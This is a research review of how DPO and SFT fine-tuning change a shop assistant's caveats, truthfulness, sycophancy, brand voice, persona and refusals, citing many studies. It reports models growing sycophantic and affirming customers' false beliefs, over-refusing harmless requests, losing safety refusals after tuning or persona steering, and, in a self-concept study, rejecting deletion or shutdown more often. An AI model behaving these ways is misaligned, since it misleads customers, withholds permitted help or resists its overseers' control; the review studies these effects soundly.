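Suppose the assistant writes, "The tent fits two adults. That assumes slim sleeping bags, and I have no measurements for the older model." An editor deletes the second sentence and saves the shorter version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The first sentence is identical in both, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and the pair only teaches the model to end the reply there instead of adding the caveat. At the next position, the chosen answer has the token that ends the reply and the rejected answer has "That". DPO raises the score of the ending token and lowers the scores of "That" and each later word of the caveat.

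SFT on the edited reply also trains the model to stop after the first sentence, but most of the update comes from the words about the tent, and it never trains on the later words of the caveat. Every reply uses the same ending token, so either method could also make the model stop early on questions about stoves and refunds. DPO probably does this more strongly for the same size of update, because the two replies it compares differ so little.

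A preference for short answers can also discourage corrections of false premises. A customer may ask how to renew the waterproof lining of a jacket that has none. "Wash it with a re-proofing spray" is shorter than an explanation of what the jacket is made of, so a labeler who chooses by length will pick the answer that accepts the mistake.

A curt correction can fare badly with an automated judge. Sharma and colleagues prepared replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model used for Claude 2. A sycophantic reply beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the error, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with a similar preference model. Still, the result suggests that corrections need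 to explain the error to win when a model is the judge, and preference pairs that favor brevity discourage such explanations.

A preference for short answers needn't by itself remove admissions of ignorance, because "I don't know" is shorter than almost any answer. But a useful admission takes longer, such as "I can't see live stock levels, so please call the store before you drive there." That reply is longer than "Yes, it's in stock", and a customer who picks the shorter one does so before going to the store and finding out whether it is true.

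Phare, a 2025 benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, provides the best-known evidence that concise answers are less accurate. Giskard changed only the prompt, not the models' weights. When told to be brief, most of the models became less reliable on facts, and scores for avoiding invented information fell by up to 20%. Giskard argued that this happened because rebutting a false claim usually takes more words than going along with it.

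A deployer can delete an instruction to be brief, and a customer who asks for details may override it. Brevity trained through preference pairs that favor shorter answers remains in the weights and may persist when the customer asks for more. But training may also be more selective than a general instruction, because the deployer can choose pairs in which the short answer keeps its caveat.

### How DPO exploits length

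DPO can also unintentionally change the length of answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists exploitation of response length and sensitivity to wrong labels among the method's known weaknesses.

Length affects the DPO loss because the loss adds up log probabilities over all the tokens of an answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 60. If training makes every token in both answers 0.1 nats less likely, the chosen answer loses 2 nats and the rejected one loses 6. The gap widens by 4 nats, although the model has learned nothing about which content is better. If the chosen answer is the longer one, making every token more likely also widens the gap. SimPO averages over tokens, so neither change would lower its loss.

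In most public datasets, raters prefer longer answers, so researchers first noticed the problem as verbosity. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO models wrote answers well beyond the lengths in their training data. They subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, which changes the margin inside the DPO loss to

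$$m' = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term is positive. The loss then treats part of the preference as already explained by length, and gives the pair less weight. In summarisation and dialogue, the correction kept answers from growing and preserved most of the gain in quality.

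When the chosen answer is the shorter one, the same setting makes training push harder towards it. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen answer of 20 tokens and a rejected one of 60, the added term is −0.4, and the pair's starting weight rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A deployer who wants to weaken the effect of length in such pairs would need a negative $\alpha$. A value of −0.01 lowers the starting weight to 0.40.

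Either way, the correction doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it changes only how much each pair counts and when its effect on training fades, not the direction in which the pair moves the model. If the editor's only change to the tent reply was to delete the caveat, length-corrected DPO still trains the assistant to leave the caveat out, but more slowly or more quickly.

### General preference data and truthfulness

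Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how learning from general preferences affects models' truthfulness. They trained four pretrained models, Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, with SFT on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF. They then applied DPO and PPO separately to each SFT model.

The researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with 817 questions and four or five options each. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both preference methods. The fall is presumably relative, such as from 40% to 30%, because the paper also reports a 150% increase in a bias score that can't exceed one.

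Li and colleagues report that most of the fall in truthfulness came from SFT. They chart the results of each stage but don't give the split in numbers, so DPO's exact share is unknown. They do give figures for a related change, the narrowing of the models' output, measured by how predictable each model's text is to the model itself. SFT accounted for 64% of the narrowing between the pretrained Llama model and its DPO version, and for 37% to 89% in the Pythia models. SFT and DPO used nearly equal learning rates, so the usual difference in learning rate doesn't explain SFT's larger effect on truthfulness.

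The starting point probably explains the difference in results. SFT changes a pretrained model a great deal because the model has to learn to behave like a chat assistant. A finished assistant has already learned this, and its TruthfulQA scores stayed largely stable after task tuning in the comparison of six objectives. The 25% fall is therefore a poor guide to what a few hundred preference pairs about camping gear would do, and it doesn't show that SFT is generally worse for truthfulness than DPO.

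The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly during SFT, and Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy was the reason. Privacy protection worsened mainly during the preference stage. The test gave the model someone's personal details, told it to keep them private, and then asked for them. Leaks rose by an average of 12%, and the researchers suggest that helpfulness pairs make a model more inclined to do whatever the user asked last. But the models became better at recognising wrongdoing, missing 56.8% of the morally wrong actions before training and 40.3% after DPO.

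### Pairs that reward honesty

The same methods can make a model more honest if the labels depend on the truth. LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, uses DPO on trivia answers with a simulated listener. The listener isn't given the right answer and judges from the wording alone whether to accept the reply. In a human study, participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after this training and about as many right ones. The model also hedged more when it was uncertain and gave more "I don't know" answers. This is good evidence that DPO doesn't inherently discourage hedging.

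*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) directly compares DPO with SFT for reducing sycophancy. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option. For DPO, the chosen answer was the model's own reply to the question without the remark, and the rejected answer was its reply with the remark. SFT used the same chosen answers. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and tested the models on new exam questions with misleading remarks. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong option that the user favoured.

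| Model | Before training | SFT on the model's own answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% |

SFT helped every model and did better than DPO on four of the five. DPO worked best on the smallest model, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more sycophantic, even though every preference pair was meant to reduce sycophancy. Gemini's accuracy on questions without a misleading remark barely changed (90.3% before DPO and 89.6% after), so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the increase.

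The preference pairs may explain the result. Gemini already resisted most of the remarks, so in many of its pairs the chosen and rejected answers probably picked the same option and differed only in wording. Pairs like these lowered the refusal rate in the SORRY-Bench experiment. The smallest Gemma model gave in more often than any other, so its pairs would have contained more real contrasts. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma 3 4B, which also gave in often but gained only 4 points from DPO.

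The results of SFT depended heavily on which model had written the training answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on the questions without a remark fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. A deployer who uses SFT on example answers copied from an old chatbot could do more harm than one who uses DPO on the assistant's own replies.

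The researchers used the same design for disguised harmful requests, with the model's refusal of the undisguised request as the chosen answer. In Gemini, DPO cut the attack success rate on one test from 67.8% to 3.5%, and SFT cut it to 2.9%. Both methods also made the model more likely to decline harmless prompts that looked like attacks. It answered 98.1% of these before training, 63.8% after DPO and 73.1% after SFT. There were only 105 such prompts, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

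### Declining and answering in the same reply

An honest assistant should also say when it lacks the information to answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 examples to train three models that accept images, using SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. They then tested the models on 900 questions that the accompanying image can't settle, such as those with a false premise or a vague description. An AI judge classed each reply as mainly an answer or mainly a refusal, and separately flagged replies that did both. In each cell, the first figure is the share of questions the model declined, and the second is the share of replies that both declined and tried to answer.

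| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 1.8% | 26.6% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% / 27.9% | 90.3% / 17.1% | 94.9% / 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% / 2.1% | 31.1% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 24.1% |
| ORPO | 83.9% / 33.2% | 87.3% / 13.4% | 94.2% / 22.3% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 2.8% | 27.7% / 1.7% | 38.9% / 2.6% |

SFT and ORPO, which directly raise the probability of the chosen answers, made every model decline far more often. DPO had a similar effect on Qwen but a much smaller one on the InternVL models, and SimPO had little effect. Mixed replies, such as "I can't tell from this photo, but it's the waterproof version", were common whenever a model had come to decline very often, whatever the training method. A customer who reads that reply will probably remember the claim that the product is waterproof.

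The mixed replies don't change the ranking. Even if all of them counted as failures for SFT and none did for DPO, SFT on InternVL3-2B would still have produced at least 59.8% clean refusals, compared with at most 40.4% for DPO. But a team that tracked only how often the model declined would have overestimated the improvement in honesty.

In one case, a plain instruction increased refusals more than DPO did. Without DPO, InternVL3-8B declined 26.6% of questions, which rose to 65.4% when the prompt told it to decline if the image lacked the evidence. With DPO, it declined 31.1% without the instruction and 70.4% with it.

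None of the trained models refused to describe any of the 176 test images, and their scores on a general multiple-choice exam with images did not change detectably. Neither check closely resembles the unanswerable questions, though, so the study can't establish whether the models learned to recognise missing evidence or to decline whole types of question. A shop could test this by photographing the same care label twice, once sharp and once blurred, and asking its assistant the same question about washing temperature for both photos.

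## Preference for a brand voice and changes in persona

A shop that trains its assistant to sound like its advertising usually wants to change only the assistant's tone. How much else changes depends on how closely tone is tied to the rest of the persona.

### Tone, self-description and values

An assistant's persona has three layers. Tone is how the assistant words things, including its jokes and exclamation marks. Self-description is what it tells people about itself, such as its name, its maker and whether it is an AI. Values show in what it does when aims conflict, for example when a customer loves a tent that won't suit her trip. A brand-voice preference pair is meant to change the assistant's tone, and perhaps its name, but not its answer to "Are you a person?" or what it says about the tent.

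The same weights produce all three layers, so training aimed at one can alter another. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) used SFT to teach five open-weight models different accounts of what they are. One version learned that it is its file of weights, and another that it is the current running process. Each trained on 1,200 short dialogues with every preference, intention and value judgement removed, but the models' choices still changed. Versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and versions that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. The study doesn't show whether a much smaller change, such as teaching an assistant to call itself Anna, also affects its choices.

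Refusals also depend partly on persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that steering a Llama model's internal activity towards a compliant persona during generation cut its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona component in a late layer brought the rate back to 96.8%. The steering was crude, and more than half of the resulting replies were degenerate text, so the experiment doesn't show how much a friendlier tone would weaken refusals. The dependence may also be avoidable. *Beyond Creed* (2026) reports that safety examples without identity claims worked better than closely matched examples that tied refusing to a creed.

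Some developers train self-description on purpose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the model's AI assistant identity as an invariant, second only to safety. Reflection taught this identity with SFT examples and then with reinforcement learning on questions that included attempts to change it.

Researchers can measure this layer by asking a model about itself many times and recording how often it names its true developer and how much its answers vary. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used this method on models after the kind of narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misbehaviour. Most gave less accurate and more varied answers. But GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code, still described itself much as before unless the researchers asked for the reply as a Python string. An assistant can therefore name itself and its maker correctly after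 its behaviour has changed.

### One pair about a tent

Suppose a customer writes, "We're finally going camping in Patagonia this July! This tent will be fine in the wind, won't it?" July is winter there, and the tent is made for summer. The shop's copywriter marks the first of these replies as better:

- "What a trip! You're going to love it, and this tent will keep you snug all the way."
- "This is a summer tent, and July is winter in Patagonia. I wouldn't rely on it in strong wind."

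The copywriter wanted warmth, but the chosen answer is also more certain, agrees with the customer's mistake and avoids saying no. As with the warranty pair, the model can learn any of these along with the voice. Unlike SFT, DPO also trains the model directly against saying "I wouldn't rely on it".

The copywriter could instead have chosen "What a trip! I'd hate the wind to spoil it, though, and this summer tent isn't up to a Patagonian winter." Both answers would then be no, and they would differ mainly in warmth. Training on this pair with DPO should do little to make the assistant more agreeable but, as with pairs of two refusals, it should also do little to teach the assistant to say no.

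### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a change of voice alters what a model says. They took 1,617 public conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five finished assistants on the rewritten replies with SFT: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They did not use DPO or any other preference method.

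The researchers measured warmth with a scoring method based on word patterns, which they checked against human ratings. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. They asked 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the medical exam MedQA, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

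The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so the average relative increase was about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions. Some remarks expressed a feeling, some described the user's relationship with the model, and some stated a wrong answer as the user's belief.

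| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little, but the larger pattern is fairly clear. Warm models did worst when the user was sad or mistaken, and they were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The excited customer with the summer tent expresses both an emotion and a false belief, although happiness alone did not significantly widen the gap.

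Controls tested whether lost capability or shorter replies explained the rise in errors. General knowledge and arithmetic scores stayed about the same, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so the models hadn't simply become less capable. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

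The most important control used the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and unemotional). Three models trained on these had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models, so fine-tuning on rewritten conversations did not by itself cause the increase in errors seen after warmth training. A system prompt asking for warmth also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently than training for warmth did.

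In the preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the rewriting instructions required GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to go beyond a friendly tone by validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance and encouragement. A model could easily extend that validation from feelings to beliefs. A brisk or dry brand voice may carry less of this risk than a caring one.

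### Whether warmth caused the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the harm. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used, SFT on the original, unrewritten replies. The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

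| Test | Before training | SFT on original replies | SFT on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| MedQA | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| MASK | 49.7% | 46.3% | 54.7% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Ordinary conversations with an older chatbot apparently made these models less accurate regardless of the replies' tone, much as old GPT-3.5 answers had made Gemini less accurate in the sycophancy experiments.

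This doesn't overturn the cold control. Ibrahim and colleagues used a tenth as many conversations and ran that control only on larger models, which may forget less. They also scored free-text answers, while Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. The newer study can't settle the question of agreement either, because its models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time before training, so warmth could hardly make them worse.

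A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth itself can make models less honest. GPT-4o answered 4,803 prompts that resembled the test questions, once in a uniformly warm tone and once in a tone chosen for each subject, such as firm when the user wanted agreement. After SFT on the warm answers, TruthfulQA scores fell by at most 2 points, but MASK scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. After SFT on the varied answers, the MASK scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. MASK has only 125 questions, and a firm answer may differ from a warm one in content as well as tone, but the uniformly warm version was less honest for all three models.

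Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded empathy. The model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and scored lower on honesty. They leave DPO to future work.

### Warmth and refusals

Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm refused about as many AdvBench requests as the originals. But the training data deliberately included conversations in which the assistant refused, which a shop's product chats would mostly lack. AdvBench requests are also blatant, and the OLMo experiments showed that the drop in refusals can be much larger on requests a model only narrowly refuses.

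In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) did find a loss of safety with other harmful prompts. SFT on warm rewrites made with the method of Ibrahim and colleagues raised the attack success rate in two of four models. SFT on EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of empathetic conversations, raised it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it rose from 40% to 75%.

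They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the replies to be warm but calming. After SFT on these conversations, all four models were warmer than before training and had lower attack success rates. When only the users' messages changed, safety improved but warmth didn't. This suggests that models can learn warmth without compliance if the data include warm replies to difficult people.

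One of the two safety tests counted a reply as harmful unless it contained refusal wording. Calming replies often include phrases such as "I'm really sorry", so the test may have overstated the improvement. All the training was SFT, so again the result applies to DPO only by analogy.

### Installing a character with DPO

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on DPO and persona in *Open Character Training*. They gave eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which had already been trained as assistants. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

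A second model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, and its answers became the chosen ones. The assistant's answers to the same prompts, in its usual voice, became the rejected ones. A deployer who rewrites old replies in a house style and treats the originals as rejected builds similar pairs. In both cases, DPO pushes the model away from its default manner, including any caution in it.

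The researchers set beta to 0.1 and added a KL penalty and a small SFT term to the DPO loss, so the results don't describe plain DPO as a hosted service might run it. In a second stage, each model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers then trained it on this text with SFT.

The researchers tested whether the characters lasted by sending 500 new prompts with instructions to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. A separate classifier tried to identify the character from each reply. Characters set by a system prompt often gave way to an ordinary assistant's voice. Steering the model's internal activity worked better than a system prompt in two of the three models. Training kept the characters most reliably on average, and adding the second stage improved on DPO alone.

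In another test, the original assistant wrote the first reply, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of each character's replies that the classifier identifies with the share of its labels that are correct.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
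| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own writing | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models usually kept the new character even when the first reply was in the old voice, but some later replies reverted to it. Judges found the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. They preferred full training to a system prompt 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

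These comparisons don't show that DPO is better than SFT at giving a model a character. The second stage used new data and followed DPO, and no model was trained with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

The full training changed more than tone. When the researchers let models choose which of two traits to express, the trained models favoured the intended traits and avoided opposite ones that the written statements had never mentioned. The harmful character gave subtly wrong advice, as intended, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 45.9% to 34.1% in Llama and from 54.7% to 35.6% in Qwen. The same procedure can thus replace an assistant's values when the preference pairs are written for a different purpose.

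Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the harmful character noticeably reduced capability, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points, several times the margin of error, with each of two other characters, the loving one and one devoted to human flourishing. Llama lost 0.5 and 3.0 points with these characters, and Gemma gained slightly. The paper shows that several Llama characters still declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style, but it doesn't measure a refusal rate.

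### Personality traits under both methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, come closest to comparing DPO with SFT on matched persona data. They generated 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of one of five personality traits. They used the replies for SFT. For DPO, they paired two replies to the same remark, with the desired trait level as the chosen answer and the opposite level as the rejected one.

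On personality questionnaires, SFT and DPO worked about equally well in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On one questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, the average for high traits was 5.0 after both methods, and the average for low traits was 1.3 after SFT and 1.4 after DPO. Their effects on TruthfulQA were very different. Without training or a personality prompt, the model scored 58.6%. Each cell gives the accuracy with the high level of the trait, then with the low level.

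| Trait | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.1% / 51.1% | 55.2% / 52.8% | 54.6% / 54.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 55.9% / 45.2% | 55.6% / 50.8% | 64.6% / 38.5% |
| Extraversion | 52.0% / 55.7% | 54.5% / 56.7% | 46.0% / 65.3% |
| Agreeableness | 52.3% / 49.1% | 54.4% / 51.6% | 59.6% / 50.6% |
| Neuroticism | 48.9% / 58.6% | 52.4% / 56.7% | 43.0% / 65.8% |

Both methods average about 54% over all ten conditions, but the gap between the high and low level of a trait averages 3.3 points after SFT and 15.5 after DPO. This may be because DPO cancels whatever the two answers in a pair share, which concentrates training on the trait and what goes with it.

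An outgoing voice is probably the closest of these to a cheerful brand voice. Training for it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 12.6 points with DPO and 4.1 with SFT. Accuracy on general reasoning also fell with DPO, from 54.0% to 39.1%, so the loss wasn't specific to honesty. After DPO for an agreeable voice, the model did slightly better on TruthfulQA than the untrained model, though one might expect that voice to be the riskiest for honesty. Its general reasoning was also much worse.

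At test time, the researchers also named the trait and its level in the prompt. A model told to be careless may have answered carelessly because of the instruction rather than the training, and gaps reached 10.7 points with prompting alone. The figures therefore don't measure how much the trained voice changes answers when nobody asks for it. The study didn't test refusals.

### Company and role voices

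No study published by early December 2026 appears to train one assistant on brand-voice data with both DPO and SFT and then measure refusals, honesty or identity. Several studies do part of this.

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a model to answer hotel reviews as a manager would. They found that models fine-tuned on managers' real replies often invented facts about guests and hotels. A manager might mention that the lift is now repaired, which the guest's review doesn't say, and a model trained on the reply learns to add such details even when the prompt doesn't contain them. The researchers extracted these facts from the replies and put them into the prompts. They then used SFT, followed by a modified form of DPO with the managers' replies as the chosen answers. Human judges preferred the results 71.8% of the time.

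Any company that trains on its staff's replies could have this problem, with either method.

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, found that as few as 100 examples could give a model a conversational tone. They checked that the content stayed similar in meaning to the original. Such a check can miss a reversed claim, because "the tent will cope with the wind" and "the tent won't cope with the wind" have the same subject and nearly all the same words.

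Role-playing research offers some evidence on refusals. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned models on 95 roles, after which the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32 and refusals on AdvBench declined. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses both SFT and DPO to improve role-playing, and *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) uses DPO to replace wordy answers with Socratic ones, but both focus on the quality of the new style.

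DPO can also change preferences that the training pairs don't address. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined open models at each stage of their development and found that the brands they recommend changed mainly during DPO, although the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. SFT had changed the recommendations little. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time as a pretrained model and 67% of the time after DPO. The developers' training runs were far larger than a shop's, but the results make it plausible that training on pairs about tone could also change which tent an assistant recommends.

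The character and warmth experiments suggest that brand-voice DPO can probably install a lasting voice, and that a warm voice could bring more errors and more agreement with mistaken customers, as it did under SFT. If the warmer answers in the pairs are also more confident and more compliant, as in the first Patagonia pair, DPO may well do more harm than SFT, because it trains on those differences. If both answers give the same verdict, DPO is less likely to change that verdict, although training on such similar pairs risks likelihood displacement.

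This evidence does not establish that DPO is riskier than SFT in general. When Vennemeyer and colleagues trained models on mathematics, SFT changed the models' Dark Triad scores more than DPO did. Customers who choose between two cheerful replies may favor the one that agrees with them, even when the shop wants to train only a style.

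## Choosing data, settings and tests that protect refusals and honesty

A deployer controls the preference pairs, the training settings and the tests, and the pairs probably matter most. The deployer can't change which text a model saw last in pretraining, though this affected how many refusals the early OLMo model kept.

### Harmful requests and hard questions

A shop that trains its model only on product questions should add some harmful requests with refusals as the chosen answers, because the model in POROver became less safe when its training data had no harmful prompts. Each pair should contrast a refusal with a harmful reply, because training on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate in the SORRY-Bench experiment. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented that drop.

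Such pairs are hard to collect from a finished assistant because it refuses nearly every blatant request, so it rarely writes a harmful reply to use as the rejected answer. It sometimes answers borderline requests, so these supply both kinds of reply, and an assistant also loses refusals most easily on them. For blatant requests, the shop can add SFT on the assistant's own refusals, which doesn't need a rejected answer. Someone has to collect and check this harmful material, and a host's screening may still block the file.

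Too many refusals in the data cause over-refusal. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used SFT to train a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helpful replies and a varying share of general data. The model declined 32.4% of harmless requests with 10% general data, 8.8% with 40%, and 5.9% with 50%. It refused all 16 harmful test prompts when general data made up 30% or less of the mix, and 14 or 15 of them when the share was higher. With so few test prompts and one run per mix, the best share is uncertain, and DPO may need a different one.

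Hedged answers need the same balance. A shop could ask its assistant each of several hundred questions with known answers ten times. Where the assistant is nearly always right, the shop would label the plain answer as chosen and the hedged answer as rejected. Where it is often wrong, the shop would reverse the labels. If every chosen answer contained a hedge, the assistant could learn to hedge everything, and customers could not use its hedges to judge which answers are reliable. LACIE and calibrated DPO suggest that DPO can teach a model this kind of distinction, but neither tested it alongside brand-voice pairs. The main effort is finding out which answers are true.

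Asking for honesty in the prompt takes less effort but is less reliable. An instruction to decline worked well in the image models that Suresh and colleagues tested. Menezes and colleagues instructed an early version of their model to indicate when it was unsure, but it answered all four test questions wrongly without indicating any doubt.

In the remaining pairs, the two answers should differ only in the trait the shop wants to change. If that trait is brand voice, both answers should state the same facts with the same degree of certainty and be about the same length. Training on pairs this similar can cause likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely, but adding an SFT term to the loss can counter this.

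### Refusals in the assistant's own words

Who writes a chosen refusal can matter as much as what it says. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to build safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the video company Bilibili in *Index SLM Technical Report*. Both used the model's ordinary reply as the rejected answer. The chosen answer was either a refusal that a person had written or one that the model wrote under a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

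The human refusals made the model refuse too much and lose earlier abilities, while the model's own refusals avoided both problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so an answer whose log probability averages −0.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 1.6, and one that averages −3 has a perplexity of 20. Training on a high-perplexity refusal forces the model towards wording it would rarely use.

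In the report's example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal is an apology that would fit any request, while the model's own refusal mentions the virus, so the two differ in content as well as authorship. The report gives no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The final DPO run used over 100,000 pairs, a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.000001 and one pass through the data.

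In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar choice on six models with seven or eight billion parameters. After SFT, each model went through DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 safety prompts. Attack success was lowest when the model wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one. Pairs with GPT-4o's answer as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one were among the worst. On those pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what to refuse.

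A model's own answers can be worse training data for factual questions. When Wang and colleagues built pairs from general prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's answers scored higher on TruthfulQA than models trained only on their own, with 49% versus 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, 50% versus 39% for Mistral-7B and 60% versus 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. A shop might therefore let its assistant write the refusals and have people or a stronger model write the factual answers.

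### How refusals survive later training

Deployers often tune a model again when products or policies change. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested which refusals last. They argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and to overwrite because it has little connection to the request. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information".

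The SFT experiment trained pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful instructions were paired with either stock refusals or natural refusals, which explained what was wrong with the request and redirected the user. The DPO experiment started from instruction-tuned models with little or no safety training. It compared a public dataset's safety pairs with pairs selected from 50 of the model's own answers. The selection favoured replies that were both safe and helpful. All the models then received more SFT on harmless instructions. The table gives the share of replies to AdvBench requests that an AI judge rated harmful, before and after this later training.

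| Safety training | Stock refusals or dataset pairs | Natural refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SFT, Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| SFT, Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| DPO, Alpaca-7B | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| DPO, Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

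Natural refusals helped a good deal under SFT and still led by 16 to 19 points after the later training. Under DPO they finally led by only 2 to 4 points, and for Alpaca and Vicuna this lead was smaller than before the later training. No method came close to preserving the original safety.

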